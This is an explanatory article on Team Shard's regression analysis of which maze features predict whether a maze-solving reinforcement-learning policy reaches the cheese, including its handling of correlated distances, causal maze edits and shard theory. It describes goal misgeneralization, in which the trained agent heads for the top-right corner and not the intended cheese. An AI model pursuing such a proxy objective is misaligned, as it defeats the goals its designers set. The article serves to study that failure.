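# Team Shard's regression analysis of when a maze-solving agent goes for the cheese

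## Choosing the mazes, the outcome and the features

Team Shard was a small research group, led by Alex Turner, that worked in 2023 on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. It studied a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. The network was rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese, but in new mazes the mouse sometimes passes the cheese and heads for the top-right corner. Peli Grietzer and Turner wanted to know which properties of a maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. They used logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a set of measurements into a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. They tried eleven measurements, three of which passed most of their checks. Much of what they could learn from the regression depended on which mazes they kept and what they measured in them, which they chose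 before fitting it.

### The network and its training

Team Shard studied a network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues took their mazes from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels.

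There were fifteen of these maze networks, according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Team Shard released in October 2023. Network n trained on mazes where the cheese lay on a random free square among the top-right n × n squares. The team mainly studied n = 5. That network has 3.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. It takes in a 64×64 color picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. Researchers call such a network a policy. This one has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

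The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese ended a training run and earned a reward of +10. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps, and by the end this policy reached the cheese in almost every training run. An appendix to the preprint, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the discount factor as 0.999, which means a reward k steps away counts for 0.999^k of its value. Cheese 20 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999^20, or about 9.80. This value depends on the number of steps to the cheese, not on how near the cheese looks in the picture.

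In testing, the cheese can be anywhere, and the policy no longer reaches it reliably. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. An agent that kept running into walls would show a failure of capability instead. The formal definition compares two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and moves in a run. P(τ | agent) is the probability of τ averaged over agents with various objectives, and P(τ | device) is its probability averaged over fixed rules that have no objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and, on average over the policy's runs, P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device).

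In the simplest version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the corner itself, so walking to the corner earned the full reward. With n = 5, the cheese may be several squares away from the corner, so the policy also had to learn something about cheese. Even so, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a stand-in for the goal until the training region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with mazes of a fixed size, calls it "cheese in the corner", and traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

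### The team and shard theory

The core of the team worked within SERI MATS, a mentorship program for alignment research. Its first long write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023), described the mouse's behavior and a set of edits to the network. Turner supervised the work and proposed the cheese vector, a change to the network's internal activity that makes the mouse largely ignore cheese. Ulisse Mini built the maze editor and devised a way to draw the policy's preferred direction at every square of a maze at once. Monte MacDiarmid worked on the code, and David Udell helped with the writing. Mrinank Sharma later drafted most of the October paper, and Austin Meek ran additional analyses for it. Grietzer collected the behavioral data and did the statistics, while Turner commented and ran further tests on the regression.

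The group took its name from shard theory, the view that trained agents are collections of decision influences ("shards"), each activated by certain contexts. On this view, an agent has several goals rather than a single objective that it maximizes everywhere, and one can guess which goals a situation will activate from what it shares with the situations in which training rewarded the agent. Training rewarded this mouse for moving toward cheese that was close both to the mouse and to the top-right corner, so the theory suggests that cheese should attract the mouse more strongly the closer it is to each. The theory also allows for the possibility that distance in the image matters, whereas an agent that simply maximized discounted reward would consider only the number of steps. Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioral experiment to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese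 still matters once the number of steps is taken into account.

### The decision square

In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it prefers. The team used a property of the mazes to find the informative ones.

Procgen builds the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with isolated cells and considers the walls between them in random order. It removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected, and it stops when all the cells are connected. The maze has no loops, because removing a wall creates a loop only when the cells on either side are already connected. Exactly one path therefore joins any two squares without doubling back, since two different paths would form a loop between where they part and where they meet again.

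The paths from the mouse's start to the cheese and to the top-right square (the reachable square nearest the maze's top-right corner) are therefore the same at first, then split at a square called the decision square and never rejoin.

For example, suppose a maze is nine squares wide and nine high, with each square numbered by column and row from the bottom left. The mouse starts at (1, 1). A corridor leads two squares right and two up to (3, 3), the decision square, where it forks. One branch goes up two squares, right two, up four and right four to the top-right square, (9, 9). The other goes right two, down two, right two and up two to the cheese at (7, 3). Row 4 is solid wall apart from a gap at column 3, so there is no shortcut from the cheese to the upper half of the maze. Any other corridors are dead ends. If the cheese were at (3, 5) instead, there would be no decision square, since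 the mouse would step on the cheese on its way to the corner. The team dropped such mazes because reaching the cheese in them would not be evidence that the mouse is drawn to cheese.

### The runs and the outcome

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 maze seeds at random between 0 and one million. A seed is the number the generator uses to build a particular maze. They ran the policy once in each maze and recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese. After filtering, 5,239 runs remained, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, or about 3,740.

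This outcome is coarse. A "no" means only that the mouse didn't reach the cheese, and in some mazes it doesn't reach the corner either. In the maze with seed 0, it tends to settle on the right-hand side, well below the top-right 5×5 region. The outcome also doesn't directly record the mouse's move at the decision square. The program draws each move at random from the policy's probabilities, and with only one run per maze, the result depends partly on chance. The mouse may also reach the cheese by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a version of the same environment with a yellow line in place of the cheese, gives a limit of 500 steps per run. In that study's small 5×5 mazes, even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object within the limit.

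The sources also disagree about how the mazes were filtered, and the conflict is unresolved. According to Mini and colleagues, the team discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. The team excluded the second group because it wanted to test behavior outside the training conditions, and it reasoned that cheese in that region is probably only a few steps from the decision square. In April 2023, Grietzer and Turner had mentioned only the decision-square filter, but they reported the same number of remaining mazes, 5,239 out of 10,000.

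The two descriptions are unlikely to both be right, because the additional filter would have removed some mazes. In the discussion under the March post by Turner and colleagues, the team mapped the mouse's success by cheese position over another 10,000 mazes, all with decision squares. Every 5×5 patch of that map held at least 35 mazes, including the patch in the top-right corner, where the mouse got the cheese every time. So some mazes have both a decision square and cheese in the top-right corner, and the team did not always exclude them. It did exclude them in the questions it put to readers before publishing any results. The README of *procgen-tools*, the team's code repository for the project, points to a notebook with the behavioral statistics but states no filtering rule.

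The difference could affect the results. The 5×5 region covers the whole of any 3×3 or 5×5 maze, so the second filter would remove every maze of those sizes. If these and other mazes with cheese near the corner stayed in, the data would include runs much like those in training, where success is nearly certain. Those runs would raise the overall success rate and make cheese near the corner look like a better predictor of success than it is in unfamiliar mazes.

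### The eleven features

The features began as impressions from watching videos of the mouse. To Turner and colleagues, the mouse seemed more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was closer to the cheese, when the decision square was closer to the top-right square, and when the cheese was closer to the top-right square. Each effect seemed gradual. Grietzer and Turner did not count these impressions as observations, since the videos are hard to interpret by eye, so they used the regression to test them.

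Each impression is vague in two respects. "Close" can refer to path distance, the number of legal steps between two squares, or to Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance regardless of walls. "The top right" can refer to the top-right square or to the whole 5×5 region where the cheese was placed in training. The team saw no reason to choose in advance, so it measured every combination, which gave ten features, two kinds of distance for each of five pairs of landmarks. In the nine-by-nine maze above, the region covers columns 5 to 9 and rows 5 to 9, and the distance to it is the distance to its nearest square.

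| Pair of landmarks | Impression behind it | Path distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and decision square | The mouse favors cheese that is near when it must choose | 8 | 4.00 |
| Decision square and top-right square | The mouse favors cheese more when it chooses near the corner | 12 | 8.49 |
| Decision square and top-right 5×5 region | The same, with the training area as the corner | 4 | 2.83 |
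| Cheese and top-right square | Cheese near the corner attracts more | 20 | 6.32 |
| Cheese and top-right 5×5 region | The same, with the training area as the corner | 12 | 2.00 |

The Euclidean distances use the Pythagorean theorem. For instance, the cheese at (7, 3) is two columns and six rows from the top-right square at (9, 9), so the distance is √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.32. The two kinds of distance can differ widely. In the last row of the table, the cheese is two squares below the training region, but the mouse would need twelve steps to get from one to the other.

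The eleventh feature is the norm of the cheese's coordinates, meaning its straight-line distance from the bottom-left square of the full 25×25 grid on which the game draws every maze. The game surrounds smaller mazes with wall, so a 9×9 maze has a margin of eight squares on every side. The norm is a cruder way to capture the impression that cheese near the top-right corner attracts the agent more. The location of a maze's top-right square depends on the maze's size, so a network has to compute it, whereas a position in the picture is given directly. Counting from (0, 0), the cheese in the example is at (14, 10), so the norm is √(14² + 10²) ≈ 17.20.

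The norm is only a loose measure of how close the cheese is to the top right. In a full-size maze, cheese in the bottom-right corner, at (24, 0), and cheese at (17, 17) both have a norm of about 24, but the cheese at (17, 17) is less than half as far from the top-right corner. Among mazes with decision squares, Mini and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between the norm and the cheese's Euclidean distance to the top right.

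One of the path distances is always the sum of two others. Because the maze has no loops, the only path from the cheese to the top-right square runs through the decision square, so its length is the sum of the path distances from the decision square to each of them. In the example, 20 = 8 + 12, and the same relation holds in every maze the team kept. A regression that includes all three distances therefore has only two independent measurements. The Euclidean distances don't add up this way, but they also tend to rise and fall together because most of them share a landmark with several others.

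## Fitting the regression and testing which distances hold up

The distances in a maze are so strongly correlated that a single regression can't show which of them matter. The team published its first regression in March 2023. A reader objected that the correlations could distort it, and in April Grietzer and Turner published a second analysis to test which results held up.

### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

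Logistic regression gives each maze a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the features, the b's are their coefficients, and b₀ is a constant called the intercept. The score z is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the mouse gets the cheese. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of 1 to 73%, and a score of 2 to 88%. A negative coefficient on a distance means that a longer distance makes success less likely if the other features stay the same.

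A fitting algorithm looks for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The team also used an L1 penalty, which makes large coefficients costly. The algorithm then minimizes

−Σ[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₖ|)

where y is 1 if the mouse got the cheese and 0 if it didn't, the sum runs over the mazes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls all the coefficients toward zero. If a feature barely improves the fit, its coefficient becomes exactly zero and the feature drops out of the model.

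The team tested each model on mazes they had not used to fit it. The model predicts success when p is above 50%, and its accuracy is the share of these mazes it gets right. The team compared this accuracy with a baseline, the accuracy of always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

### The March regression

Turner and colleagues fitted the March regression to runs in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Grietzer, who had consulted a statistician, started with all eleven features and then refitted the model without each one in turn. Removing any one of four features noticeably lowered accuracy. A model with only those four was as accurate as the full model. Dropping any of the four from this smaller model made it less accurate, and adding any of the other seven didn't improve it.

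Three of the four coefficients were negative: −2.786 for the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the top-right square, −1.084 for the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.623 for the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fourth, for the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region, was +1.326. The team had expected it to be negative, and it was when they used that feature alone.

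The four-feature model was right in 83.3% of the test mazes, compared with 69.1% for the baseline, so it made a little over half as many errors.

### Braun's objection

In a comment on the March post, Dan Braun warned against interpreting the coefficients of correlated features, because even their signs may be misleading. Braun suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the coefficients changed on different data.

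Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. The path distances are an extreme example because the whole path from the cheese to the top-right square is always the sum of its two parts (20 = 8 + 12 in the nine-by-nine maze). A model with a coefficient of −0.1 on the whole path adds −0.1 × 20 = −2 to the score. A model with +0.5 on the whole path and −0.6 on each part adds 10 − 4.8 − 7.2, which is also −2. The two models give the same score in every other maze too, so no amount of data can distinguish them, even though the whole path's coefficient is negative in one and positive in the other. The L1 penalty would select the first model because its coefficients are smaller, which is not evidence about the mouse. When features are strongly correlated but not exactly related, one set of coefficients does fit best, but only by a little, and a slightly different sample can give quite different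 values.

The same sum weakens the first step of Grietzer's March procedure. With all eleven features in the model, dropping the path distance from the decision square to the cheese loses no information, because the other two path distances still determine it. Any loss of accuracy at that step must have come from the penalty or another detail of the fitting. The later steps, which used only four features, don't have this flaw.

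### Each distance on its own

Peli Grietzer and Turner responded to Braun in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (April 2023), using the 5,239 mazes that remained after filtering. They first ran a separate regression for each feature. They fitted each model to a random 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the accuracy over 1,000 such splits.

| Feature | Accuracy alone |
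|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Path distance, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 73.5% |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |
| *Baseline: always predict that the mouse gets the cheese* | *71.4%* |
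| Norm of the cheese's coordinates | 71.3% |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right square | 71.2% |
| Path distance, decision square to top-right square | 70.9% |
| Path distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% |

Six features beat the baseline. All of them measure how far the cheese is from some landmark, and their coefficients were negative, as the team expected.

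The other five features may still be related to the outcome. A feature can improve accuracy only if it lowers the predicted probability below 50% in some mazes, so one that moved the mouse's chances between 65% and 80% would leave every prediction unchanged. The Euclidean distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region is tied for last in the table, yet it was one of the four features that the March model needed.

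### How much the distances overlap

The path distance and the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Grietzer and Turner computed variance inflation factors to measure how much such overlap affects a regression. A feature's factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other features can predict. The factor estimates how many times the overlap multiplies the variance of the feature's coefficient. A factor of 1 means no overlap, and the team treated anything above 4 as a warning.

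For the three features that Grietzer and Turner eventually kept, the variance inflation factors were 1.05 for the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the top-right square, 4.64 for the path distance from the cheese to the decision square, and 4.66 for the Euclidean distance between the cheese and the decision square. The correlation of 0.886 between the last two distances explains nearly all of their inflation, since it alone gives a factor of 1/(1 − 0.886²), or about 4.65. The standard error of each distance's coefficient is therefore about 2.2 times (√4.65) what it would be if the two distances were uncorrelated.

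The overlap is much worse among all six successful features. Mini and colleagues reported variance inflation factors between 5.16 and 8.01 for four of them, and about 108 for the Euclidean distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5×5 region. These two distances are nearly interchangeable, so a regression that includes both can hardly separate their effects.

### The six-feature regression and the sign-flip test

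On a statistician's advice, Grietzer and Turner looked for features that predicted success on their own, improved accuracy in combination with others, and had no sign flips, meaning that their coefficients didn't switch between positive and negative when the other predictors or the data changed. They fitted the six successful features together and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits. The table shows this fit and three smaller models they tried afterwards.

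| Feature | Six features | Three features | Three plus one | Three plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right square | −2.522 | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Path distance, cheese to decision square | −1.200 | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to decision square | −0.523 | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right square | 1.142 | – | 1.099 | 0.038 |
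| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 0.282 | – | – | – |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | −0.003 | – | – | – |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | – | – | – | 1.239 |
| Intercept | 1.418 | 1.355 | 1.380 | 1.389 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

In the six-feature model, the coefficients of the first three features stayed negative, as they were when each feature was used alone. Of the other three coefficients, two became positive and one fell almost to zero. Grietzer and Turner repeated this test dozens of times and got much the same result.

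In the October paper, Mini and colleagues give the coefficient for the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the decision square as +0.523, while every other entry matches the April table. They probably left out a minus sign, because a positive value would be a sign flip and they state that this feature never flipped.

Stable signs across 2,000 random splits are weaker evidence than they may seem, because any two of the fitting sets share about four-fifths of their mazes. A quirk of this sample would show up in nearly all of them. Grietzer and Turner also fitted regressions to 200 random subsets of their features, which is a more direct test of multicollinearity. The coefficients on the two distances between the cheese and the decision square never changed sign. The coefficient on the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the top-right square had "a few sign flips", and those on the remaining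 features flipped much more often.

Mini and colleagues instead report that none of the three features ever flipped in this test. They also say the subsets were drawn from the six successful features, whereas Turner, replying to Braun, mentioned a "larger set of variables". Six features have only 63 non-empty subsets, so 200 draws would have included many repeats, while eleven features have 2,047. Turner's description therefore seems more likely, and so does the April account of the results, since a few flips would not be surprising for a feature whose variance inflation factor can reach 108.

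### The three-feature model

With only the three stable features, accuracy was 82.4%, 1.7 points lower than with six. Adding the path distance from the cheese to the top-right square recovered all of the loss, but that feature had a positive coefficient. When Grietzer and Turner also added the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, accuracy rose only to 84.5% and the path distance's coefficient fell from 1.099 to 0.038, so the two features evidently carried much the same information. Grietzer and Turner chose not to interpret either one, because each helped only with its sign reversed and neither matched a mechanism they found plausible. Leaving both out makes the model easier to understand, but it omits information that helps predict the mouse's behavior.

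The write-ups don't give the units of the coefficients, which the analysis code should settle. They can't be per square. In the nine-by-nine maze, the three distances are 6.32, 8 and 4, and the score would be

1.355 − 1.405 × 6.32 − 0.577 × 8 − 0.516 × 4 ≈ −14.2

which means a chance of less than one in a million. Other mazes would fare similarly, although the mouse gets the cheese in 71.4% of them. The likely explanation is that the team standardized the features, subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies between mazes). Analysts often do this before applying an L1 penalty, because otherwise the penalty depends on the units of measurement.

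On that assumption, all three features are zero in an average maze, and the score is just the intercept, 1.355. The mouse's probability of getting the cheese is then 1/(1 + e^(−1.355)), or about 80%. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the top-right square, the score is 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and the probability is about 49%. If instead the path from the decision square to the cheese is one standard deviation longer, the probability is about 69%. The Euclidean distance would usually grow too, and if both increase by one standard deviation, the probability is about 57%.

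The 80% for an average maze is consistent with the overall rate of 71.4%, because the probability can fall much further below 80% in hard mazes than it can rise above it in easy ones. The coefficients imply an overall success rate of about 71% if the scores follow a bell curve and the distance from the cheese to the corner is independent of the other two distances. This match supports the assumption that the team standardized the features.

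### Dropping one feature at a time

Grietzer and Turner next removed each of the three features from the model.

| Feature removed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | – |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right square | 75.9% | 6.5 |
| Path distance, cheese to decision square | 81.9% | 0.5 |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to decision square | 81.7% | 0.7 |

The first loss is far too large to be chance. The other two are small because the two distances to the decision square can largely replace each other. Using only the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the top-right square gives 77.3% accuracy. Including both distances to the decision square raises this by about five percentage points, and including either one alone gives most of that gain.

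Whether both are needed depends on accuracy losses of 0.5 and 0.7 points. The standard error of an accuracy of 82.4% on 5,239 mazes is √(0.824 × 0.176 / 5,239), or about 0.5 points, so each loss is about as large as the uncertainty in a single accuracy figure. Averaging over many splits doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every split uses the same mazes. Comparing two models on the same mazes is more precise, since only the mazes where one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Neither write-up reports how often this happens, but if it happened in 4% of mazes, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points. The losses would then be roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

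Grietzer and Turner were confident that the path distance influences the mouse, partly because of experiments with hand-edited mazes. They argued that the Euclidean distance probably has its own influence, since removing it reduced accuracy about as much as removing the path distance did. That argument is weak, because removing either of two closely correlated features can reduce accuracy by a similar amount even if only one of them affects behavior.

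### New runs and other networks

Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. The ranking of the features and the pattern of sign flips were the same, but the three-feature model was now no less accurate without the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the decision square. They called this their biggest source of doubt about that feature. They also suspected that the effect would be clearer in the network's move preferences around the decision square than in whether the mouse eventually got the cheese, but they had not collected statistics on those preferences. The March post had made the effect a headline result, but Turner would no longer have done so.

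Mini and colleagues are less cautious in the October paper. They write that their conclusions held on another set of 10,000 mazes but don't mention the exception. In the main text, they still present Euclidean distance as predictive after controlling for path distance, and they conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature model to 13 of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, using about 550 mazes for each. The table lists the networks by n, the width of the training region, which is 5 for the team's main network. It omits n = 1 and n = 2 because those networks didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

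| n | Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right square | Path distance, cheese to decision square | Euclidean distance, cheese to decision square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
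| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The path distance to the decision square and the Euclidean distance to the top-right square have negative coefficients in all 13 networks. The coefficient for Euclidean distance to the decision square is negative in nine networks (though very close to zero in two of them), exactly zero in three, and positive in one. An L1 penalty often keeps one of two correlated features and discards the other, especially in a small sample, so the zeros don't prove that this distance is irrelevant in those three networks.

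The data only loosely separate the effects of the two distances to the decision square, as the row for n = 5 shows. With 5,239 mazes, this network's coefficients were −0.577 for path distance and −0.516 for Euclidean distance. With about 550 mazes, they were −0.348 and −0.745, which reverses their order. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is a coincidence, but under multicollinearity the combined effect of two features typically stays steady while the division between them shifts.

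## Asking whether the predictive distances are causes

A distance can predict whether the mouse gets the cheese without affecting its choice, because mazes that differ in one distance usually differ in other ways too. A better test than regression is to change one distance, keep the others the same and see whether the policy acts differently. The team did this for some of its features and got the clearest results for the path to the cheese.

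### The path to the cheese

Grietzer and Turner edited large mazes to add steps to the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances. In the nine-by-nine maze described earlier, this would be like blocking a direct four-step corridor from (3, 3) to (7, 3), forcing the mouse to take the eight-step route through the bottom row. The longer route reliably made the mouse less likely to turn toward the cheese. Mini and colleagues show a pair of such mazes, in which the policy is far less likely to pursue the cheese when the route is long.

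This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers lengthened the route themselves and changed little else. However, they describe their experience with these edits as extensive but not rigorous, and they don't report how many mazes they tried. Moving walls can also add turns to a route, so the policy might be responding to the turns rather than the number of steps.

The regression result could also arise if route length had no effect on the mouse's decisions. The policy picks its moves at random from its probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to stray. Suppose the mouse is heading for the cheese, takes the right step 98% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one. It would reach cheese 5 steps away 90% of the time (0.98^5) but cheese 20 steps away only 67% of the time (0.98^20). The actual mouse can turn back, so the effect would be weaker, but distant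 cheese would still be harder to reach. Before publishing any results, the team asked readers to register predictions, and one reader gave a 40% chance that this kind of artifact explained all of the path distance's predictive power.

The regression can't rule out that the mouse strays more often on longer routes, because it only records whether the mouse eventually got the cheese. In the edited mazes, Grietzer and Turner looked at the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square was toward the cheese. This is a single step regardless of the route's length, so straying can't explain the change. The path distance therefore seems to influence the choice, although straying may account for part of its coefficient in the regression.

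### The cheese's distance from the corner

The strongest predictor was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. Grietzer and Turner report that hand edits to this distance also changed how often the mouse got the cheese, and Turner and colleagues give an example from two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-step detour to get the cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, the mouse won't make even a two-step detour. The cheese in the second maze is closer to the decision square both in steps and in a straight line, so the other two features would predict the opposite. But this is only one pair of mazes, and the team chose it to illustrate the effect.

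The team mapped the mouse's success rate by cheese position and found that the rate fell, though not linearly, as the cheese moved away from the corner. The map doesn't isolate the effect of this distance, because cheese can be far from the corner only in large mazes, where routes also tend to be longer. The team noted that the map was not direct evidence of causation.

A reader of the March post asked why the corner would matter, given that convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in the image. It probably matters because the network's final layers are fully connected. They have separate weights for each position in the convolutional layers' output, so they can treat cheese near the corner differently from cheese elsewhere.

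Later work on the network found a possible mechanism. In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training program for alignment researchers, studied one channel of the last convolutional layer (one of the grids of numbers the layer produces). When the channel's total activation was high, the mouse almost always went up. If the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 region, up was nearly always the way to the cheese. If the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up from the decision square about 95% of the time in 25×25 mazes, but this was usually the wrong way. The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel indicated the right direction.

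The researcher then set this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The channel therefore affects what the mouse does. Its signal is reliable when the cheese is where it was in training, but it can lead the mouse away from cheese in other places.

The mouse may also go to the corner first and look for cheese from there, which would make it more likely to find cheese near the corner. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a version of this idea on one of the maze networks from Langosco and colleagues. They placed the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The policy moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, toward the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. Reaching the corner evidently didn't make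 the mouse go for the cheese. However, the cheese was far away in this test, and the explanation is most plausible when the cheese is close to the corner.

### The straight-line distance to the cheese

Hand edits gave much less support to the third feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Grietzer and Turner found these edits harder to make and tried fewer of them. The results were mixed, and they described them as often suggestive but hard to interpret.

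In the nine-by-nine maze, the decision square is at (3, 3) and the cheese is at (7, 3), √40 squares from the corner at (9, 9). Changing only the third feature by moving the cheese would require another square √40 from the corner. The only one is (3, 7), which is also four squares from the decision square. Moving the decision square instead would change its own distance from the corner.

In September 2024, a participant in a course on AI alignment tested how far the cheese's influence extends in this network by removing all the walls from a maze and putting cheese in various places. The cheese strongly changed the policy's preferred moves nearby and barely affected them far away. Even when the mouse was far from the cheese, a simple classifier could tell from the activations in most layers whether the maze contained cheese. The cheese made a larger difference to activations in the later layers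 as the mouse got closer.

These results suggest that nearby cheese matters more, but they don't show which kind of distance is responsible. In a maze without walls, the number of steps is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, which is at most √2 times the straight-line distance, so the two measures are even harder to separate than in an ordinary maze.

### The feature with the unexpected sign

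The March regression contradicted the team's expectation that the mouse would favor the cheese more when the decision square was close to the corner. In April, Grietzer and Turner dismissed this result as a statistical artifact and also set aside the path distance from the cheese to the corner. Yet adding this path distance to the three-feature model raised accuracy by 1.7 points, more than either distance to the decision square contributed.

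Let c be the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, k the number from the decision square to the corner, and w the number from the cheese to the corner. Since the maze has no loops, w = c + k, so if c stays the same, w can increase only if k does. A positive coefficient on w in a model that already includes c therefore means that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther from the decision square.

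This also explains why the sign changes. Used alone, w reflects both a longer path to the cheese, which makes the mouse less likely to get it, and a longer path to the corner, which makes the cheese a better alternative. The first effect can hide the second until the model includes c. Grietzer and Turner's rule against sign flips helps avoid misleading coefficients, but it also excludes real influences that other features mask. They also observe that the two rejected features add little to each other, which is expected because both indicate how far the decision square is from the corner.

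An agent that discounts future rewards would show the same pattern. Suppose it values the cheese at C and the corner at K, and each step multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. At the decision square, the cheese is worth Cγ^c and the corner is worth Kγ^k. The logarithm of the ratio between them is

ln(C/K) + (k − c) ln(1/γ)

which increases with k and decreases with c. Since k = w − c, this is the same as

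ln(C/K) + (w − 2c) ln(1/γ)

If the log-odds of choosing the cheese are proportional to this quantity, w should have a positive coefficient and c a negative one twice as large per step. The fitted coefficients were 1.099 for w and −1.211 for c. These are probably per standard deviation rather than per step, in which case they would match the prediction if the standard deviation of w were about 1.8 times that of c. The write-ups don't give the standard deviations, but the team's data would show whether this is true.

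The size of the effect is harder to explain this way. At the training discount factor of 0.999, twenty extra steps reduce a reward's value by only about 2%. The agent would have to discount more steeply than that or be very sensitive to small differences in value.

A commenter on the March post reached a similar conclusion without algebra. If a longer walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a longer walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to go to the cheese. Another reader suggested that the positive sign might be a linear model's best approximation to a nonlinear relationship. Lengthening only the route to the corner and checking the mouse's first move could test these explanations, but the write-ups don't report such a test.

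At least one reader had doubted the team's expectation in advance. The registered questions asked whether each kind of closeness would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, controlling for the other distances. This reader gave 90% and 92% for the cheese being close to the top-right square (in a straight line and in steps), but only 35% and 32% for the decision square being close to it, which left about a two-thirds chance of no effect or the opposite effect. The questions about path distances were flawed, because none of c, k and w can vary while the other two stay fixed.

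### Shard theory or a utility function

Grietzer and Turner thought shard theory described the mouse's behavior more naturally than a utility function, which assigns values to outcomes for the agent to maximize. They argued mainly that straight-line distances wouldn't matter to an agent that assigns a fixed value to the cheese and to the corner and discounts both over time.

Of the three features, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would support this argument most directly, but its effect is the least certain. The evidence for the cheese's distance from the corner is much better, and it does count against an agent with two fixed values. But Grietzer and Turner concede that a slightly different utility function might explain it. This agent would receive value on every turn, with more value closer to the corner, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It would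 also discount future value and not know that the cheese ends the run. Going to cheese far from the corner would take it away from the squares it values most, and a long path would delay the bonus, so it would show both of the well-supported effects.

Such a model could also produce the positive sign on the distance to the corner, because a detour gives up less value when the most valuable squares are far away. Grietzer and Turner doubted that it would predict the mouse's choices well but thought it deserved a fair test, which they had not yet run. Without that test, their case against simple utility functions depends heavily on the third feature, which made no difference to accuracy in their second batch of runs.

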